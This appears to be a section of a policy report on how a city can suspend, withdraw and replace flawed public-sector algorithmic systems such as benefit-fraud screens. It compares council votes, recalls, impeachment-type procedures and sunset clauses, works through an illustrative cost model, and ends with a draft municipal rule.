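Most public AI systems have less work to hand over than Horizon, and their owners can stop them much sooner. A withdrawal order should still set out what happens next, with a deadline and a named official for each step.

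The first step is to suspend the system. Staff should stop acting on its output, including any action already under way, such as collecting a debt or investigating a family. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud for about two years despite known errors, and some of those wrongly accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. Switching off the system would have done little for them if the state had kept pursuing the debts.

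When an agency cancels an AI system, people have to take over the work, ideally under a fallback plan that the agency has already rehearsed. Johnson and colleagues report that officials scrambled to train human assessors after courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care. If a benefits office has too few staff to check every claim on time, it can pay first and check a sample afterwards, so that the delay burdens the city and not the claimant.

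Owners leave out reopening past decisions more often than any other step. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner did not reconsider decisions that the algorithm had already influenced. Britain's exam boards were an exception and reissued everyone's grades. In Arkansas, three people who sued over cuts to their home care shared a $460,000 settlement, but hundreds of others affected by the same algorithm received nothing.

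Relying on appeals would repeat that result. If an audit found that 5% of a system's 4,000 refusals were wrong, and only 30 of those 200 people appealed, the other 170 would never get their money. The agency should instead write to everyone the system refused and have staff decide each case again, starting with people who face eviction or prosecution. Redden and colleagues argue that the state should have to prove guilt because it has far greater resources than the person it accuses. By the same reasoning, a refusal or debt should lapse if the agency cannot justify it by a set date.

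Redress on this scale can take years. According to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026), redress for the Horizon scandal had exceeded £1.7 billion by October 2026, with 87% of claims settled, and postmasters have until summer 2027 to apply. Ministers have also announced an investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon.

The city must keep the system's records, settings and earlier versions until the last reopened case closes, but no one should use them for new decisions. The city can then delete personal data that no other law requires it to keep, and the supplier should confirm in writing that it has deleted its own copies.

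Contract terms can make a withdrawal much more expensive. Indiana hired a company to automate its welfare system, and thousands of people lost food stamps, medical cover or other benefits. The company still expected the state to honour the contract, and they fought a long court case. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu dates from 1999, yet a Post Office notice from 2021 describes new terms on access to Fujitsu's intellectual property and on the handover to another supplier. A city should settle such terms before it signs, while the supplier still wants its business. The terms should let it end the contract for a capped fee without proving fault, and get its data back in a format other software can read.

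Even after an AI system's user accounts are closed, its fraud scores may remain in case files or another department's database, where a caseworker could rely on them years later. The official in charge should trace every place that received the system's output, delete or clearly mark the old scores, and disconnect the software. An independent auditor can then check that nothing still uses the system.

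Finally, the order should bar the agency from buying the same function under another name. PredPol, which sold software that predicted where crime would occur, renamed itself Geolitica one month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software. It also replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the software.

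A ban that named only "PredPol" would not have covered either of its successors. A withdrawal order should instead describe what the system does, for example "software that uses past crime records to choose where police patrol", and should cover free trials and tools included in larger packages. If a supplier later produces something better, the body that ordered the withdrawal can lift the ban after a public vote on the new evidence.

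## Choosing among the procedures, with a worked draft for one city

A city can combine ways of withdrawing an AI system, because recall elections, impeachment, votes of no confidence and sunset clauses have different weaknesses.

| | Recall election | Impeachment | Vote of no confidence | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months | Months | Days to weeks | Nothing happens until the set date |
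| Cost | High, unless the vote shares a day with another election | Medium: investigators, auditors and a tribunal | Low | Medium: a review before every renewal |
| Proof of fault | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| If nobody acts | System stays | System stays | System stays | System ends |
| Protection of minorities | Weak, because the majority decides | Strong against unlawful or inaccurate systems only | Depends on whether councillors must give reasons | Weak, because the same majority can renew |
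| Openness to capture | Suppliers can fund campaigns | The deploying body can withhold evidence | Suppliers and unions can lobby councillors | Suppliers can lobby before each renewal |
| Fit with a system that has no office | Good if the ballot names a use | Poor without a new law | Good | Very good, because it limits a permission |

A council vote is usually the quickest procedure. In San Diego, the full council made its decision 26 days after the committee vote described in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026). Checking a petition alone can take that long. In Colorado Springs, opponents of a councilman filed a recall petition on 23 October 2025 and handed in signatures on 29 December. According to the City of Colorado Springs, the clerk ruled on 28 January that too few were valid. A sunset clause can be slower still, since a fault that appears at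 a random point in a three-year term will last 18 months on average before the permission expires.

Popular votes are also expensive. KTVU's *Here's how much it will cost* reports an official estimate of $19 to $21 per voter for a stand-alone election in Oakland, California. At that price, a vote among 200,000 adults would cost about $4 million, which may be more than the AI system itself costs. Holding the vote as part of a scheduled election saves most of the money. BenitoLink puts the cost of a recall in San Benito County, California, at $10,000 to $15,000 on the June 2026 primary ballot and nearly $100,000 as a separate election.

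Some of the best evidence on how minorities fare comes from Switzerland, where municipalities decide whether immigrants become citizens. Residents of most municipalities used to vote on each applicant. Federal Court rulings between 2003 and 2005 led about 600 municipalities to hand the decision to elected councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* covers about 1,400 municipalities and finds that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once councillors decided. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so a sudden change in who applied cannot explain the rise. Councillors may have been as prejudiced as the voters, but they had to justify a rejection, and a court could review their reasons.

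A council that keeps a lawful fraud screen usually faces no such review. The Swiss result therefore supports a council vote over a popular vote only if the council must publish its reasons and someone can challenge them.

### A simple model of the two errors

A withdrawal procedure can fail by keeping a bad system or by removing a good one. A drafter can compare procedures by estimating what both errors would cost:

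Expected cost = p[bHT + (1 − b)Hd] + (1 − p)aL

Here p is the chance that the system is bad, H is the harm a bad system does each month, and T is the number of months it would otherwise run. The procedure keeps a bad system with probability b, and otherwise removes it after a delay of d months. It removes a good system with probability a, which causes a loss of L.

This example uses p = 0.2, H = $0.2 million, T = 24 and L = $1.5 million. These and the other figures in the table are invented. The last two columns give the expected cost in millions of dollars.

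| Procedure | d | b | a | Cost if L is 1.5 | Cost if L is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.584 | 1.304 |
| Impeachment-type procedure | 12 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.648 | 0.720 |
| No procedure | None | 1 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 |

For the council vote, the risk of keeping a bad system contributes 0.3 × 0.2 × 24 = 1.44, and the delay in removing one contributes 0.7 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.28. The sum is 1.72, and multiplying it by the 0.2 chance that the system is bad gives 0.344. Wrongly removing a good system adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.24, for a total of 0.584.

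When losing a good system costs $1.5 million, a council vote is slightly cheaper than impeachment because it is faster. The two procedures cost the same when the loss is about $1.94 million. If the loss is $6 million, as it might be for ambulance dispatch software, impeachment is much cheaper because it removes good systems a tenth as often, and the council vote is worse than having no procedure.

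The result also depends on how long the drafter expects each mistake to last. Hovenkamp's *Antitrust Error Costs* describes a similar problem in competition law. Frank Easterbrook argued in 1984 that markets soon correct monopolies while courts' mistakes persist, so wrongful intervention seemed the worse error.

A supplier could likewise promise to repair any fault within six months. If T falls from 24 months to 6, having no procedure costs $0.24 million, less than either procedure. The drafter should therefore ask how quickly the supplier has repaired earlier faults. Robodebt's central fault went uncorrected for more than four years.

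### What the model leaves out

The formula omits the cost of running the procedure, which for a stand-alone popular vote could exceed every figure in the table. It also omits how the prospect of withdrawal affects behavior. A department that fears losing a system may test it more carefully or may avoid buying useful software.

The formula also does not distinguish between a small harm to everyone and a severe harm to a few. A monthly harm of $0.2 million could mean $1 for each of 200,000 adults or $1,000 for each of 200 people.

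Above all, the model leaves out consent. It treats removing an accurate system as a mistake, even if the people subject to the system do not want it. In the British part of *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders*, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). When the two were equally fast and accurate, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for the public servant. Telling participants that claimants could ask for redress made no detectable difference to their preferences.

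*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) connects rightful rule with "a credible second look" at decisions, and adds that the second look must be more than theatrical. Even an accurate system can lack legitimacy without one. This requirement can therefore help a city choose a procedure for dealing with faults, but it cannot settle whether the city should keep a system that works.

### A draft rule for the city

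The imaginary city of 200,000 adults has 12,000 benefit claimants and 20 councillors. Suppose it uses a classifier to screen benefit claims for fraud, and staff then approve or refuse them. The city could adopt this rule:

1. **Fixed term.** Permission to use the system ends 365 days after it goes live. The council may renew it for up to 1,095 days at a time, but only after an independent audit has been public for 30 days.
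2. **Petition.** The council must vote on ending the system if 2,000 adult residents sign a petition within 90 days. Signatures from 600 people who have applied for the benefit in the past two years have the same effect, whether or not those people can vote in city elections. The election office checks the signatures within 14 days. After a vote, petitioners must wait 180 days to try again, unless the system changes significantly or new evidence emerges.
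3. **Suspension.** If 40 people report the same kind of fault within 30 days, the auditor has 14 days to recheck 400 refusals chosen at random, and 40 from each group the complaints concern. A three-member tribunal suspends the system within seven days if at least 28 of the 400 refusals, or seven of any group's 40, were wrong. It does the same if the city's lawyers advise that the method is unlawful. It then has 60 days to decide whether the fault is real.
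4. **Council vote.** The council votes within 45 days of a valid petition or a motion by four councillors. Ten members must be present, and the system ends if more vote to end it than to keep it. The council publishes its reasons within seven days. It cannot restart a suspended system until the tribunal finds no fault or confirms a repair.
5. **Fallback.** Within five days of a suspension or withdrawal, a named official and six trained caseworkers take over. They pay claims on time, check one in ten afterwards, and rehearse the handover once a year.

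*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work in Montreal, similarly proposes combining scheduled reviews, reviews after warning signs, and contract clauses for pausing or ending a system. It uses a paid panel of 12 to 18 residents instead of a tribunal. The panel meets quarterly and can recommend a pause. Such a panel is well suited to disputes about values, but a city would still need statisticians to judge error rates.

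Mushkani acknowledges that organised interests could capture the panel, and proposes term limits and conflict-of-interest rules. The thesis focuses on urban planning, and Mushkani writes that systems close to enforcement, such as fraud screens, need further safeguards. Nobody has yet tested the framework or the draft rule through a full cycle of purchase, complaint, update and expiry.

### The case against each choice

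Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested a first term of three years. The main argument against shortening it to one year is that the council will have too little evidence, but the auditor can provide some evidence by rechecking refusals without waiting for appeals.

The draft sets its petition thresholds below those for a recall in San Diego or a referendum request in Finland because its petition forces only a council vote. A citywide recall in San Diego needs signatures from 15% of registered voters, or 122,936 people (City of San Diego, 2025). In the imaginary city, 15% of adults would be 30,000. Finland's local government law, published in English by Finlex, lets 4% of residents aged 15 or over request a municipal referendum, which would be about 8,000 adults here. Finland also lets people who use a municipal service submit proposals about it, which is a precedent for giving claimants their own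 route.

The best reason to raise the thresholds is that 600 people, 0.3% of the adult population, could repeatedly take up the council's time. Participants in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of how people challenge public-sector AI, raised the problems of excessive challenges and attempts to game a system. But they saw collective challenges as more effective than individual ones where a pattern of decisions was at fault. The 180-day wait limits the burden, and checking signatures is cheap. Voice of OC (2023) reports that checking 6,617 signatures in Santa Ana, California, cost $22,936, or about $3.50 each. About a fifth were invalid, so organisers who need 2,000 valid signatures should collect at least 2,500.

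A separate route for claimants is worth having despite this drawback, because non-claimants in the British study misjudged what claimants would accept. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits or knew a claimant. A councillor who once received benefits may therefore be no better at standing in for claimants than one who never did.

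The thresholds are fixed numbers of people because percentages of turnout can produce absurd results. San Angelo, Texas, requires recall signatures equal to 30% of the votes cast in the official's last election. Petitioners there needed 2,971 signatures against the mayor but only 47 against a councilman whose election had drawn 155 votes (San Angelo LIVE!, *Recall Petitions Will Be Costly for San Angelo Taxpayers*, 2026). Fixed numbers need updating as the city grows, which the council could do after each census.

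Suspension raises a harder objection, which is that an unelected tribunal could stop a programme that elected councillors approved, on evidence the department has not yet had a chance to contest. American courts face a similar problem when they issue temporary orders. Judge Richard Posner wrote in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986) that a judge acting on an incomplete record should risk the mistake likely to do less harm.

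For an AI system, that means suspending it if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × G, where P is the chance that the fault is real, B is the irreparable harm from leaving a bad system running, and G is the irreparable harm from stopping a good one. If two months of a bad system would cause $0.4 million of irreparable harm, and two months without a good one would cause $0.2 million, the tribunal should suspend the system whenever P is above one-third. Harm that the city can repair later does not count, so a debt collected two months late matters little compared with an eviction, which may be permanent.

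*Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls Posner's attempt to reduce procedure to formulas "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner conceded that judges usually cannot quantify the factors, so the draft sets the threshold number of wrong refusals in advance, and the tribunal does not have to estimate P during a dispute. If a group's true error rate were 5%, the auditor would find seven or more errors in only about one in 300 samples of 40.

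Suspension also gives the city much of the benefit of a fast decision without making the final one less careful. In the error model, suppose suspension cuts the impeachment-type procedure's delay from 12 months to one, but the tribunal wrongly suspends a tenth of good systems for two months, costing $0.1 million a month. The expected cost then falls from $0.648 million to $0.356 million, below the council vote's $0.584 million. These figures are also invented, and the saving depends on the tribunal meeting its seven-day deadline.

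A critic could say that a council vote leaves the decision with the body that bought the system, and that voters have a better claim to the last word on a question of consent. A city that agrees could let petitioners who lose the council vote put the question on the ballot at the next scheduled election, though claimants would then be a small minority of the electorate.

The council's own thresholds are also debatable. Four councillors can force a vote. Finland's rule for removing local officials, which lets a quarter of the council start the process, would require five. A low threshold lets a small party force votes for publicity, but a higher one could keep concerns shared by only a few districts off the agenda.

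The fallback's main drawback is its cost, because keeping six trained caseworkers reduces the savings that justified buying the classifier. In ordinary months, however, the caseworkers could recheck refusals under the auditor's supervision, which would preserve their skills and give the council the error rates it needs.

### An accurate system that people reject

Suppose the auditor finds eight wrong refusals in a sample of 400, or 2%, and no group fares much worse. Many residents still object to software judging people who need help. Campaigners collect 2,600 signatures in 60 days, and the election office accepts 2,050 of them two weeks later.

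Nothing suggests a fault, so the system keeps running while the council prepares to vote. The council must vote by day 119. If councillors vote 11–9 to end the system, the caseworkers take over by day 124. If they split 10–10, the system stays until its permission next comes up for renewal.

Under the error model, an 11–9 vote to end the system is a $1.5 million mistake. Councillors may reasonably decide that respecting residents' wishes is worth that much, provided they know the price. They should use the 45 days before the vote to learn how the system works and what replacing it would involve. Two parties on Amsterdam's council, for example, asked for an extra technical session on the Smart Check algorithm and its evaluation before the council's decision in April 2024, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

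Hans de Zwart, the outside adviser on Smart Check, argued that the city had not sufficiently shown that the system was useful. The city could have resolved that objection with better results. De Zwart also questioned whether it was desirable to use AI on people as vulnerable as benefit applicants, a concern that would apply even if the system were perfectly accurate. The draft rule lets a council act on either objection.

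### A popular system that harms a small group

Suppose the system saves money and 70% of adults support it, but it misreads changing incomes. The city has 1,200 claimants with irregular wages, and a quarter of the refusals in that group are wrong. Half the group would have to sign a petition to force a council vote without help from other claimants, and they would probably lose.

The suspension clause gives them a better chance. Once 40 of them report wrong refusals within 30 days, the auditor rechecks the two samples. The main sample contains 19 errors in 400, or 4.75%, fewer than the 28 needed for suspension, so a rule that measured only the citywide error rate would leave the system running. But the other sample contains 40 refusals of people with irregular wages, and ten are wrong, three more than the clause requires. The tribunal therefore suspends the system no later than 51 days after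 the first of those reports.

The council may still want the system back, perhaps by 16 votes to four, but it cannot restart the system on its own. The department has to correct how the classifier handles irregular wages and test the new version on past claims. If the auditor then finds only two errors in 40 refusals from the group, the tribunal can confirm the repair and let the system resume. The city also reopens the earlier refusals.

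The clause works here because the harm appears as wrong refusals. If the system were accurate but its flags led to a home visit for every claimant with irregular wages, the tribunal might find no fault. Those claimants could gather 600 signatures with others and make the council explain itself, but the system would stay unless a majority of the councillors voting chose to end it.
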